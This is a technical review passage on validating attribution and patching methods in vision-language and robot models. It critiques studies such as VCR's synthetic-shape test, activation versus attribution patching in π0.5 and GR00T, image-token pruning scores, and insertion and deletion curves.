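The attention mask, which stops the model from attending to the visual tokens, came closest to real removal. Every other method ranked the 100 questions in nearly the same order as the mask did, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.947. But the average score for wrong answers was positive under three methods and negative under the other three. The choice of method would hardly matter in a study that only ranks examples, but it could reverse a conclusion that depends on the sign of the score.

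Even the effect of complete removal has to be compared with the right baseline. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models answered 34% to 38% of questions correctly across twelve benchmarks when given no image. If the answer stays the same after a feature is removed, that doesn't prove the model ignored the feature, since the remaining evidence may support the same answer.

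Liu and colleagues strongly corrupted the visual tokens by adding noise with a standard deviation three times that of the original token values. If the noise is independent of those values, the total variance is 1 + 9 = 10 times the original, and the image accounts for only a tenth of it. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for yes-or-no questions. The total effect therefore reflects the loss of nearly all usable visual information, not just the object in the question. The noisy tokens may also be unlike any that a real image produces.

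To avoid noise, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used pairs of natural images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. When they patched the multilayer perceptrons of BLIP and LLaVA, two older multimodal models, early and middle layers appeared important with these pairs, but only the last layer did with Gaussian noise. They conclude that noise is unreliable. Part of the difference could also arise because swapping the images removes what distinguishes a puppy from a goat, while noise removes the grass as well. In the even narrower design described in *V-SEAM* (2025), researchers edit an attribute, object or relation in the image and patch only the tokens that changed.

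Some results depend less on how the input is corrupted. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrupted the image given to Qwen3-VL-4B and restored the clean activations of the text tokens. On questions about relations between objects, the model answered correctly about 95% of the time whether the corrupted image was noise, black or white. On recognition questions, it was correct 81.9% of the time with noise and 91.7% with a black or white image.

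Liu and colleagues also have evidence that does not depend on noise. Scaling down the components they found with noisy tokens reduced hallucinations on intact images. This supports their choice of components, though it doesn't confirm the size of each component's effect.

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) found that pasting objects into pictures could change how image-only detectors labelled other objects in the scene. The measured effect of adding an object thus includes its effect on how the model recognises the rest of the scene. An edit that looks convincing to people can still mislead a model. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) reports plausible inpainted reconstructions that led a captioning model to name the wrong objects or attributes.

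A neutral replacement is especially hard to find in medical images, because the absence of something can itself be a diagnostic sign. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes replacing pixels with their average across healthy patients. The classifier's confidence could still fall because the input is unnatural, and the study rejects such ablation tests as a measure of attribution quality in its setting. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews more elaborate methods, such as averaging the output over several plausible replacements, and warns that they can introduce their own artifacts.

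The choice of replacement can change which attribution method appears best. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of image-only detectors, switching from blur to the average colour of each channel changed the ranking of the methods. Both rankings came from the same images, so the sample did not cause the change. However, all the confidence intervals under average-colour replacement included zero, so the new ranking is uncertain.

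### Matching the score to the intervention

A gradient-based score estimates the effect of a particular change. If researchers make a different change in their experiment, a low correlation between the scores and the measured effects may reflect this mismatch rather than a fault in the scores.

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, demonstrates this in a vision-only model of the fruit fly's visual system, which detects motion. The model has 604 connections, each representing all the contacts from one type of cell to another. This is few enough to test them all, one by one. With M for the strength of the model's motion response, the effect of connection j is

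eⱼ = (M with all connections intact − M after intervening on j) / M with all connections intact

The researcher can set the connection's current to zero or replace it with another current, such as the connection's average during the same film. However, that average carries information about the film. When Dhawan used it, small sets of connections seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour in 16 cases, but in 13 of them no path led from the light receptors to the output. Dhawan therefore used average currents from other films, which showed motion in different directions.

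A score that predicts the effect of setting a connection to zero can fail to predict the effect of replacing its value. Suppose, as an invented example, that the output is the sum of the values carried by two connections. Connection A carries 5 units in every film, while connection B carries 3 units in this film and an average of 1 in the others. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting B to zero lowers it by 3. Replacing each value with its average from the other films changes the output by 0 for A and by 2 for B, so B now has the larger effect.

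Dhawan computed attribution patching scores for both interventions. The score for zeroing is the gradient with respect to the connection's strength, multiplied by that strength. The matched score subtracts the estimated contribution of the replacement current. The table compares both with the effects of replacement, averaged over ten trained models and two motion responses.

| Measure of agreement | Matched score | Score for zeroing |
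|---|---|---|
| Spearman, all 604 connections | 0.872 | 0.126 |
| Spearman, top 100 connections | 0.783 | 0.132 |
| AUROC for the 20 largest effects | 0.970 | 0.933 |
| Share of its top 20 that are correct | 0.655 | 0.485 |

The score for zeroing correlated strongly with the effects of zeroing (Spearman 0.900 and 0.886 for the two responses).

The mismatched score has an AUROC (called AUC earlier) of 0.933 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.126. The two differ because the AUROC depends only on how well the score separates the true top 20 connections from the other 584, regardless of the order within each group. The Spearman correlation depends on the order of all 604, most of which are outside the top 20.

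Suppose a score ranks the true top 20 connections above the other 584 but orders the connections within each group at random. Its AUROC is 1, but its expected Spearman correlation is only about 0.10, because separating the two groups determines very little of the full ranking.

Even a high AUROC allows many ranking errors. At 0.933, an average connection from the true top 20 still has about 39 of the other 584 ranked above it, compared with about 18 at 0.970. This helps explain why fewer than half of the mismatched score's own top 20 are correct. The correlation is just as low among the top 100, so the problem is not confined to connections with negligible effects. The mismatched score could be of some use to an auditor making a shortlist, but its values are a poor guide to the relative size of the effects.

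VCR's score and its test also involve different changes. The score describes the effect of a tiny push to the activation along one direction at the last token, whereas the test compares whole images, and changing an image can move the activation in many directions at once. Steering the model a tiny distance along the concept vector would match the score exactly, but the result would agree with the gradient almost by definition and would not show whether the vector labelled "red" has anything to do with red objects. Comparing images does test that, but the resulting correlation is harder to interpret.

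### Log-probabilities and probabilities

The score and the effect may be on different scales even when the change is the same. VCR's score is the slope of the log-probability of "positive". For the synthetic shapes, Janizek and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" to add up to 1, then measured the effect as a difference in probability.

Suppose a feature raises the logit of "positive" by 1 in each of two models, and both models put all their probability on "positive" and one other word. If a model gives "positive" probability p, the word's log-probability initially rises by 1 − p per unit of logit, and its probability by p(1 − p).

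| Model | P("positive") without feature | P("positive") with feature | Effect | Slope of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.731 | +0.231 | 0.50 |
| Confident in "negative" | 0.01 | 0.027 | +0.017 | 0.99 |

The confident model has about twice the slope but only about a fourteenth of the effect. A score based on the slope would rank the two models in the wrong order, although it would have the right sign for both. For a model that is equally confident in "positive", with p = 0.99, the slope is 0.01 and the effect is 0.006, which are both small. Images that the model confidently classifies as "positive" therefore contribute little when VCR averages slopes over images.

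Multiplying each slope by p converts it to the probability scale. The slopes become 0.25 for the unsure model and 0.0099 for the model confident in "negative", which restores the correct order. Researchers could also use the difference between the two logits for both the score and the effect. In this example, the score and the effect would then each equal 1 in both models.

The rescaling can also create a mismatch. If a feature raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" by the same amount relative to all other words, the log-probability of "positive" goes up but its rescaled probability does not change. This matters little in a model that already puts nearly all its probability on the two words.

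### Noise in the measured effect

Random errors in the measured effects lower the correlation that even a perfect score can reach. If the errors are independent of the true values and of one another, the expected correlation is approximately

r(observed) = r(true) × √(Rₛ × Rₑ)

where Rₛ and Rₑ are the reliabilities of the scores and the effects. The reliability of the effects is the share of their variance that is real:

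Rₑ = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Suppose the true effects of a set of features have a standard deviation of 0.02, and a researcher measures each effect with the two groups of 100 images described earlier. The error variance is 0.028², or about 0.0008, so Rₑ = 0.0004/0.0012 = 0.33. Even a perfect score would then have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the measured effects. Paired edits with a standard error of 0.005 would raise this limit to 0.97. A wider range of true effects also raises the limit. If fine-tuning increased their standard deviation to 0.10, the group comparison would allow a correlation of 0.96.

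Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating the measurement and correlating the results. Dhawan measured every effect three times, and the lowest Spearman correlation between repeats was 0.9823, so measurement noise cannot explain the mismatched score's 0.126. But the repeats used the same films, so they don't show how much the effects would change with other films. Repeats that retrain the model mix measurement error with real differences between the trained models.

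Wen and colleagues used a similar check to judge how well models agree with people. They split the people who described each edited scene into two groups of about five. The groups agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, so it is fairer to compare the models' 57% to 65% with 73% than with 100%. Seven of the models also agreed less with people when the models gave one fixed description instead of five sampled ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human descriptions, but averaging over five descriptions may also have reduced noise.

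The attenuation formula, which divides the observed correlation by √(Rₛ × Rₑ), does not correct for errors that the scores and effects share. These errors can raise the correlation as well as lower it. In the synthetic experiment, Janizek and colleagues computed the scores and effects from the same test images, so an unusual set of images could affect both.

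## A test with known dependencies in fine-tuned vision-language models

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether an attribution score is right, because nobody knows for certain which features the model relies on. Janizek and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling how their synthetic shapes were linked to the label. The idea came from Elements, a set of synthetic images that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining Explainability* to study what concept activation vectors can pick up besides their concept.

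### Eight pairs of features and 400 models

Each picture uses one of eight pairs of features, such as red and green rectangles, or squares and circles. The program includes or omits each feature separately, so a picture can have a red rectangle, a green one, both or neither. It also randomizes positions and background greys.

For each pair of features, Janizek and colleagues made training sets of 400 pictures, half labelled "positive" and half "negative". They set the correlation between the first feature and "positive" to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and gave the second feature the opposite correlation. For example, if red has a correlation of 1 and green −1, every positive picture should contain red and no green, and every negative picture green and no red.

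In the main experiment, the researchers trained only the final transformer block of OpenFlamingo-4B to complete "This image is" with "positive" or "negative". Training took five passes through the 400 pictures in batches of eight, or 250 updates. They fine-tuned one model for each combination of eight feature pairs, five correlations and ten bootstrap replicates, which gave 400 models. Each model has a score and an effect for each of the two features in its pair, which gives the 800 points.

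The researchers used 200 new pictures, with the two features balanced, to measure the effects. The effect of red is the average rescaled probability of "positive" for the 100 pictures with red minus the average for the 100 without it.

### Image counts that miss the stated correlations

The paper's appendix gives two formulas for how many training pictures contain the first feature. With ρ for the intended correlation and 200 pictures per label, they are

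positive pictures with the feature = (200/2) × (ρ + 1)

negative pictures with the feature = (200/2) × [1 − (ρ + 1)/2]

These counts don't produce the intended correlations. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative pictures with the feature, and p is their average, the actual correlation is (p₊ − p₋) / [2√(p(1 − p))].

| Intended correlation | Positives with feature | Negatives with feature, as printed | Actual correlation | Negatives needed |
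|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 100 | −0.58 | 200 |
| −0.5 | 50 | 75 | −0.13 | 150 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | +0.26 | 100 |
| +0.5 | 150 | 25 | +0.63 | 50 |
| +1 | 200 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |

At an intended correlation of zero, each feature in the pair would appear in half the positive pictures and a quarter of the negative ones, so each would weakly predict that a picture is positive.

This is probably a misprint. Removing the division by two from the second formula gives exactly the intended correlations. The description of a later experiment also fits the corrected formula. It equates a correlation of −0.8 with a feature that appears in 10% of positive and 90% of negative pictures, whereas the printed formula would put the feature in 45% of negative pictures. The code that accompanies the paper would show which formula was used.

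Even if the researchers did train on the wrong counts, the damage to the validation would be limited, because they measured the effects in each model directly. Wrong counts would change which dependencies the models learned. For instance, fewer models might have strongly negative effects, and a narrower range of effects can lower a correlation. But each of the 800 points would still pair a score with a measured effect. The error would mislead only readers who took the "zero" models as examples of no dependence.

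### Six pairs that worked and two that failed

Across all 800 points, the Pearson correlation between VCR's scores and the measured effects was 0.53. This figure combines differences between features, training conditions and replicates. The p-value of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴⁹ was calculated as if all the points were independent. Janizek and colleagues also calculated a separate correlation for the 100 points in each pair.

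| Pair | What the program draws | Words scored | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | Rectangles | As planned | Above 0.6 |
| One, many | One large ellipse, or 6 to 10 small ones | As planned | Above 0.6 |
| Horizontal, vertical | Bars | As planned | Above 0.6 |
| Square, circle | Outlined shapes | As planned | Above 0.6 |
| Empty, filled | Ellipses | "Loops", "spots" | Above 0.6 |
| Striped, solid | Rectangles | "Bars", "cube" | Above 0.6 |
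| Left, right | Ellipses | As planned | Not significantly positive |
| Top, bottom | Ellipses | As planned | Not significantly positive |

The researchers repeated the experiment with the fourth-from-last block trained instead of the last, and with both versions of a smaller model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, and report the same general trend each time. These repeats make it unlikely that the result depends on a particular choice of model or block, but all four settings use the same model family and the same kinds of picture. OpenFlamingo also receives its images through a frozen CLIP encoder (*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, 2025). OpenCLIP, which labels the images, reproduces this type of model, so the two may represent shapes and colours similarly. The labels could be less suitable for a model with a different encoder.

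The labelling step is also the most likely reason for the two failures. VCR relies on OpenCLIP, rather than the program's record of where an ellipse is, to judge how well a word like "left" fits the picture, and models of this type are bad at left and right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten of them on photographs of two objects. Each caption placed one object to the left or right of the other, and the model had to give the higher score to whichever image matched the caption, the photograph or its mirror image. After correction for a general preference for unflipped photographs, accuracy was between 0.471 and 0.510, where 0.5 is chance. Yet a linear probe trained on the correct answers could tell left from right using a component of the same image vectors, with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99, so the vectors contained information that comparing them with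 ordinary captions didn't recover.

The text side may contribute too. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoder kept 98% of the word-level signal for colour in a sentence but only 52% of the signal for spatial relations. Both studies concern relations between objects rather than the location of a single ellipse in the frame, so they make this explanation plausible but don't prove it.

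Concept vectors can represent position. Nicolson and colleagues made vectors for "stripes on the left" in image-only networks, using example pictures that really had stripes on the left. But OpenFlamingo may also have failed to learn the position features. Their effects would then all be close to zero, leaving little for the scores to correlate with. To separate these explanations, researchers could fit the concept vectors to the program's own record of each picture instead of OpenCLIP's labels and see whether the correlation rises, which would mean the labels were at fault.

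### Four words chosen after the results

For two of the six successful pairs, Janizek and colleagues replaced the words they had planned to score, because "empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" were not significantly important. They instead used the words that had ranked highest: "loops" for empty ellipses, "spots" for filled ones, "bars" for stripes and "cube" for solid rectangles. They argue that these words make sense, since every shape in the striped and solid set was a rectangle.

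This explanation is reasonable. OpenCLIP has no information about what the researchers intended, and "loops" may well describe a hollow ellipse better than "empty" does. An auditor using VCR would also look through the top words. But the vocabulary had 10,000 words, so there were many chances to find one that fits. The test as originally planned succeeded for four of the eight pairs.

The choice of words could have inflated the correlations. If 10,000 unrelated words each had a random correlation with 100 independent effects, the highest would be about 0.37, well below 0.6. Chance could produce a higher correlation here, because replicates of one condition are not independent. However, the researchers picked words for their importance and plausibility and did not search for the highest correlation with the effects. It would be cleaner to choose the words on some of the replicates and calculate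 the correlation on the rest, or to choose them on one model and test them on another.

The researchers could recognise "cube" as a name for solid fill because they had drawn the pictures, but an auditor who found "cube" at the top of a list for an unfamiliar model might conclude that the model responds to boxes.

### A baseline that never looks inside the model

Janizek and colleagues compared VCR with a much simpler score, the Pearson correlation between OpenCLIP's labels for a word and the model's outputs for the same pictures. This CLIP-only score resembles an earlier auditing method called MA-MONET and uses no activations or gradients. In all four settings, it tended to agree with the measured effects slightly better than VCR did.

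The researchers expected this, because VCR has to learn a concept vector from a small number of pictures and so picks up more noise. The arithmetic makes the result even less surprising. Suppose OpenCLIP's labels were perfect, with 1 for every picture with red and 0 for every picture without. Since half the test pictures contain red, the CLIP-only score would be

correlation = effect / (2 × standard deviation of the outputs)

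For instance, an effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would give a score of 0.8. Apart from the scaling, the baseline is then the measured effect, calculated from the same 200 pictures. If the labels are imperfect, the baseline is a noisy version of that effect.

This seriously limits what readers can conclude about VCR from the 0.53. The balanced pictures make the effects trustworthy, but they also remove any difference between a feature that changes the output and one that merely accompanies it. A score that measured only association would therefore pass the test, and one such score did pass it.

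VCR is also a closer relative of the baseline than its use of gradients suggests. The researchers read the activations from the final transformer block, and the layers after that block stayed frozen. Every fine-tuned version of a model therefore turns those activations into word probabilities by the same rule. What differs from one version to the next is the activations, and with them the concept vectors. Suppose the ridge penalty λ is very large and both labels and activations are centred on their averages. The concept vector then points along Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of picture i and aᵢ its activation, and the VCR score is proportional to

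Σᵢ yᵢ (ḡ · aᵢ)

where ḡ is the average gradient. The term in brackets is a straight-line approximation of the model's log-probability for picture i, so the sum measures how far labels and outputs rise and fall together, much as the baseline does. With a smaller penalty, the regression has more freedom to adjust for other features that tend to appear alongside the concept. A plain correlation makes no such adjustment. The difference should show up when the features in the test pictures are no longer balanced.

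### The shifted test

Janizek and colleagues ran that experiment on the six pairs that had worked. In training, the first feature of each pair, which they call "reliable", appeared in every positive picture and no negative one. The second, "spurious" feature appeared in 10% of the positive pictures and 90% of the negative ones, so a model could learn to treat it as a sign that a picture was negative. In the 200 test pictures, the reliable feature still appeared in every positive picture and no negative one, but the spurious feature appeared in 80% of the positive pictures and 20% of the negative ones.

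This creates the same problem as the laterality marker in the imagined X-ray model. If a model used only the reliable feature, the CLIP-only score for the spurious one would still be +0.6 with perfect labels.

Ten replicates of each of the six pairs gave 60 runs on OpenFlamingo-4B. VCR gave the spurious feature a negative score in 92% of these runs, while the baseline did so in only 18%. Both methods gave the reliable feature a positive score in almost all runs (98% for VCR and 100% for the baseline). The researchers saw a similar trend in the other three settings.

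This is the best evidence in the paper that VCR reflects more than associations in the test pictures. VCR could easily have failed, because a concept vector can become entangled with another concept. Nicolson and colleagues show that a vector labelled "striped" can also encode "red". In the shifted pictures, the reliable and spurious features have a correlation of 0.6. A vector for the spurious feature that also encoded much of the reliable one would have received a positive score.

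The design makes the baseline's failure almost inevitable, though. Suppose the reliable feature raises a model's output by α, the spurious one lowers it by β, and the two effects add up. The covariance between the spurious feature and the output is then 0.15α − 0.25β, so the baseline gets the sign right only if the model relies on the spurious feature more than 60% as heavily as on the reliable one (β > 0.6α). The 18% is evidence that association can mislead badly, but it doesn't measure how often association would mislead an auditor whose images have a weaker shift. If the two features were uncorrelated in the test pictures, the baseline would get the sign of any real negative effect right.

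The 92% also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers counted every negative score for a spurious feature as correct. They expected a model to "ignore or inversely weight" the feature, but if a model ignores it, the true effect is about zero and a negative score is wrong. The 92% is how often the scores matched the direction the researchers expected from training. They compared the scores with measured effects separately, using correlation.

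A negative score can arise without a negative effect. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that concept vectors taken from a model's fitted weights can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, because the weights also have to cancel out other signals. In an invented example, an activation has two entries. The reliable feature adds (1, 0) and the spurious feature adds (0.6, 0.8). The weights that detect only the spurious feature point along (0, 1), because they must not respond to the reliable one. If the gradient of the model's answer is (0.8, −0.6), adding the spurious feature changes the answer by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, but its sensitivity score is −0.6. The shifted test would count that score as a success. Nobody knows how often this happened in the 60 runs, and with a different geometry the error could go in the opposite direction.

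Finally, the roles were fixed in all six pairs. Red, for example, was always reliable and green always spurious. A method that always gave the second feature in each pair a negative score would have been right 100% of the time. Such a bias is unlikely to explain everything, because in the first experiment VCR's scores for these pairs followed the effects as training changed. Swapping the roles in half the runs would have ruled out this explanation.

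### Ink marks, faces and scalps

On real skin images, the researchers used VCR to find a suspicious feature and then tested it with an intervention. They started from the odd finding that adding labelled example images to the prompt made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct better at classifying lesions on darker skin and worse on lighter skin. They ran VCR separately for each skin group, with and without the examples.

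"Tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) or both were among the top concepts that raised "malignant" in three of the four cases. The exception was lighter skin with examples in the prompt. The images that best matched these words mostly showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding. The researchers therefore predicted that adding ink would raise the probability of "malignant" in those three cases but not in the fourth.

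The purple dots the researchers drew on generated skin images had that effect. Four predictions, including one of no effect, are harder to get right by luck than a single prediction that ink matters. But a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another don't prove that the groups differ. To show that, the researchers would need to test directly whether the change in one group differs from the change in the other.

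The prediction was based on VCR's own significance test, under which a concept can also become more significant simply because the auditor draws more bootstrap samples. The test recalculates the concept's score on bootstrap samples of the images and applies a t-test to the results, with a strict correction for the number of concepts. The spread of the bootstrap scores already estimates the standard error, but the t-test divides it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples.

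The model may instead have taken the dots for lesions, since the generated skin had none and the dots were dark, round and 60 pixels across. Brown or green dots of the same size would have shown whether the colour of surgical ink matters.

For OpenFlamingo-4B, the concepts that lowered "malignant" included "collar", "neck" and "teeth", whose matching images showed faces and necks, and "hair", whose matching images mostly showed scalps. The researchers predicted lower probabilities of "malignant" for skin patches on faces and scalps than for plain skin. They confirmed both predictions, but only on lighter skin. To gain statistical power, they used ten randomly rotated, shifted and cropped copies of each picture. If their t-tests counted those copies as separate pictures, the p-values are too small.

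In their discussion, Janizek and colleagues describe these results as lower predictions for identical lesions on a face or scalp, and warn of missed diagnoses. But the pictures contained no lesions, so the experiment shows only that the background shifts the model's general tendency to answer "malignant". It leaves open whether a real melanoma on the scalp would get a lower probability than the same melanoma on an arm.

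All three interventions tested concepts from the top of VCR's lists and came out as predicted. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants leads to follow up, but it is much weaker evidence about the order of the concepts further down, because the researchers drew no comparable pictures for words with middling or negligible scores. They also didn't report whether the CLIP-only score would have led them to the same ink marks, faces and scalps.

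## Tests by patching and by removing image tokens

Janizek and colleagues tested attribution scores for named visual concepts. Others have tested scores for smaller units, such as a network layer, an image token or a patch of a photograph.

### Corrupted instructions in two robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching with activation patching in two robot models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. In both, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert turns random noise into a movement that fits them. The researchers sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and measured the error between the model's output and the demonstration.

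The researchers corrupted the instructions in five ways: they replaced words with synonyms ("mug" became "cup"), replaced words with more general terms ("drinking vessel"), reversed directions ("left" became "right"), named an object that appears in none of the scenes, such as a trombone, or deleted the whole instruction. They then ran the model on the corrupted instruction, restored one layer of the action expert to its activation under the original instruction, and recorded the change in error. Attribution patching estimated the same change from gradients.

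The estimates correlated strongly with the measured effects in GR00T (Pearson 0.946, Spearman 0.972) but only weakly in π0.5 (Pearson 0.089, Spearman 0.097).

The paper gives no sample sizes for these correlations, but readers can work them out. The standard p-value depends only on the correlation r and the number of points n, through

t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

Each data point is probably one layer under one type of corruption, averaged over many inputs. The values for π0.5 fit 63 points, or 54 without the reversed directions. Dropping that one type of corruption removed nine points, which suggests nine layers and seven types, counting the noun and verb versions of synonyms and general terms separately. GR00T's p-value of 8.26 × 10⁻⁴⁹ implies 98 points, which matches 14 layers and seven types.

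A correlation over such points mixes comparisons between layers with comparisons between corruptions. GR00T's effects were concentrated in its early layers, so part of the 0.946 correlation could come from scores being larger for early layers than for late ones. The researchers also used the attribution results to choose which layers to test with exact patching. If the gradients missed an important layer, it would probably be absent from the comparison.

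The two methods differed most on reversed directions in π0.5. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate effects, gave this corruption the largest positive scores, but activation patching measured negative effects. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, at least 38 times as large in magnitude.

It is unclear whether restoring the original direction helped or hurt π0.5, though the methods disagree in either case. Under the printed formula, a negative effect means that error fell, but the discussion treats a negative effect as a sign that the corruption may have helped.

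Excluding these nine directional points raised π0.5's Spearman correlation to 0.251. Even if the other 54 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.49, and the researchers apparently chose the exclusion after seeing how badly the nine points fitted. These points may also come from fewer tasks than the others, because a direction can be reversed only when the instruction contains one.

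Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the gradient's errors build up over the layers between the patch and the output. But the estimates were accurate for GR00T, whose action expert has 32 layers, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation. The disagreement also weakens the paper's conclusion that π0.5 is slightly more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, because that conclusion comes from attribution patching, which was unreliable in that model.

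### Removing image tokens one at a time

A multimodal model can turn one picture into hundreds of tokens, and discarding most of them makes the model faster. In *Beyond Correlation*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well scores that are quick to compute identify the tokens worth keeping. For each of 200 questions about photographs, they set 32 of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B to zero, one at a time, and recorded the absolute change in the log-probability of a fixed answer.

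A pruning method has to choose which tokens to remove before the model finishes its calculation. The researchers therefore measured the effects on both a provisional answer read from layer 9 and the final output.

| Score | Spearman, layer 9 | Spearman, final output | Share of the top 8 tokens found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.29 | 0.25 | 40.4% |
| Straight-line gradient estimate | 0.52 | 0.43 | 54.2% |
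| ZOO-Prune sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.57 | 64.8% |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.68 | 0.59 | 67.5% |
| Gradient magnitude, corrected | 0.72 | 0.67 | 73.9% |
| Exact effect at layer 9 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 77.5% |

ZOO-Prune, an earlier pruning method, estimates sensitivity by making small changes to the tokens. Its agreement with effects on the provisional answer is 0.61, and attention's is 0.29. For the final output, which matters more to a user, the figures are 0.57 and 0.25. Guessing would find 25% of the top eight tokens.

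Each correlation in the table is the mean of 200 correlations, one per question, so it measures how well a score ranks tokens within an image rather than across all 6,400 tokens. If a score were unrelated to the effects, its correlation over 32 tokens would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a correlation of 0.25 on one image would be weak evidence of a relationship. The mean over 200 independent questions would have a standard error of about 0.013, so attention does carry some information about the effects.

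The corrected score had a correlation of 0.74 with the final effects on the 64% of questions where the provisional and final answers agreed, but 0.55 on the rest.

Surprisingly, the straight-line estimate ranked the tokens less accurately than the gradient magnitude, even though the magnitude is not an estimate of the effect. Both are computed from the products gₖvₖ, where g is the gradient and v is the token's vector. The straight-line estimate is the absolute value of the sum of these products, and the gradient magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the products are 3 and −3, the straight-line estimate is 0 and the magnitude is about 4.2. Because the measured effects are absolute values, this test does not measure how well either score predicts whether a token raises or lowers the answer's probability.

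Zheng and colleagues also prove that attention alone cannot determine a token's effect. Two networks can give a token identical attention while one of them does not use its content.

The researchers also deleted tokens to check the measured effects. Setting a token to zero keeps its position in the sequence, whereas deleting it shortens the sequence and changes how the model distributes its attention. The effects of zeroing and deletion had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.82, so a score that ranked tokens perfectly by the effect of zeroing would reach only 0.82 against deletion. The corrected score reached 0.63.

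The effect of removing one token is also a poor predictor of the effect of removing hundreds. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the complete pruning method kept 128 of 1,296 tokens and retained 88.9% of the model's performance, compared with 79.0% for the attention-based FastV. CDPruner, which selects a varied set of tokens, retained 85.2%. Variety helps because neighbouring tokens often carry the same information, so a model can lose any one of them with little effect, but not all of them.

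### Insertion and deletion curves

The usual test of image attributions in vision-language models removes many regions cumulatively. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced it for image-only classifiers. In the deletion test, the researcher removes regions from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability of the original answer. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. (Some papers, such as *DEX-AR* (2026), define the deletion score so that higher is better.)

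Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a full picture and 0.10 for a blank one. The dog's head adds 0.50, its body 0.20, its leash 0.10 and the grass nothing. The table shows three possible rankings.

| Order of removal | Probability at the start and after each removal | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, leash, grass | 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
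| Body, head, leash, grass | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Head, grass, body, leash | 0.90, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The first deletion area is (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10/2)/4 = 0.300. The other two rankings have equal areas even though one puts the wrong region first and the other puts irrelevant grass above the dog's body.

The size of the scores doesn't affect the curve either, so scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same curve as 4, 3, 2 and 1. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a measure called MAS, which penalises a method when the share of the total score removed so far differs from the share of the response lost.

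In the example, the effects of the regions simply add up, so the two areas always sum to 1.00 and the insertion test adds no information. In real models, the regions interact. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this with EAGLE, a method that searches for the best order of regions. At each step, it looks for the region that does most to make the chosen regions sufficient for the answer and the remaining regions insufficient. The table shows the results of searching with one or both of these goals, using image captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

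| Goal of the search | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen regions sufficient | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Remaining regions insufficient | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

If effects simply added up, all three searches would find the same order.

Interactions can also make correct single-region scores fail the test. Suppose the dog's head and body are interchangeable, so that either one adds 0.70 and adding the other has no further effect, while the leash still adds 0.10. Removing only the head or only the body then changes nothing, and a ranking by exact single-region effects puts the leash first. The deletion area for that ranking is at least 0.55, worse than the 0.425 for the order head, body, leash, grass. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a language-only study, argues that scores from zeroing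 each feature should in theory set the upper limit on these tests, but this holds only without strong interactions of this kind.

### Results on vision-language models

Yuan and colleagues tested their own method, VTRACE, and seven others on Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept the model's original response fixed, blurred image patches in up to 20 groups, and measured the likelihood of that response after each step. On the MMStar benchmark, VTRACE had an insertion area of 0.600 and a deletion area of 0.352, compared with 0.563 and 0.384 for the runner-up, AttnLRP.

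The insertion and deletion tests can rank methods differently. On a set of visual puzzles given to InternVL3.5-8B, Attention Rollout, a simple attention method, had a slightly better insertion area than VTRACE (0.622 against 0.617) but a worse deletion area (0.270 against 0.239). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a vision-only study, found that deletion gives better scores to sharply focused maps and insertion to spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one.

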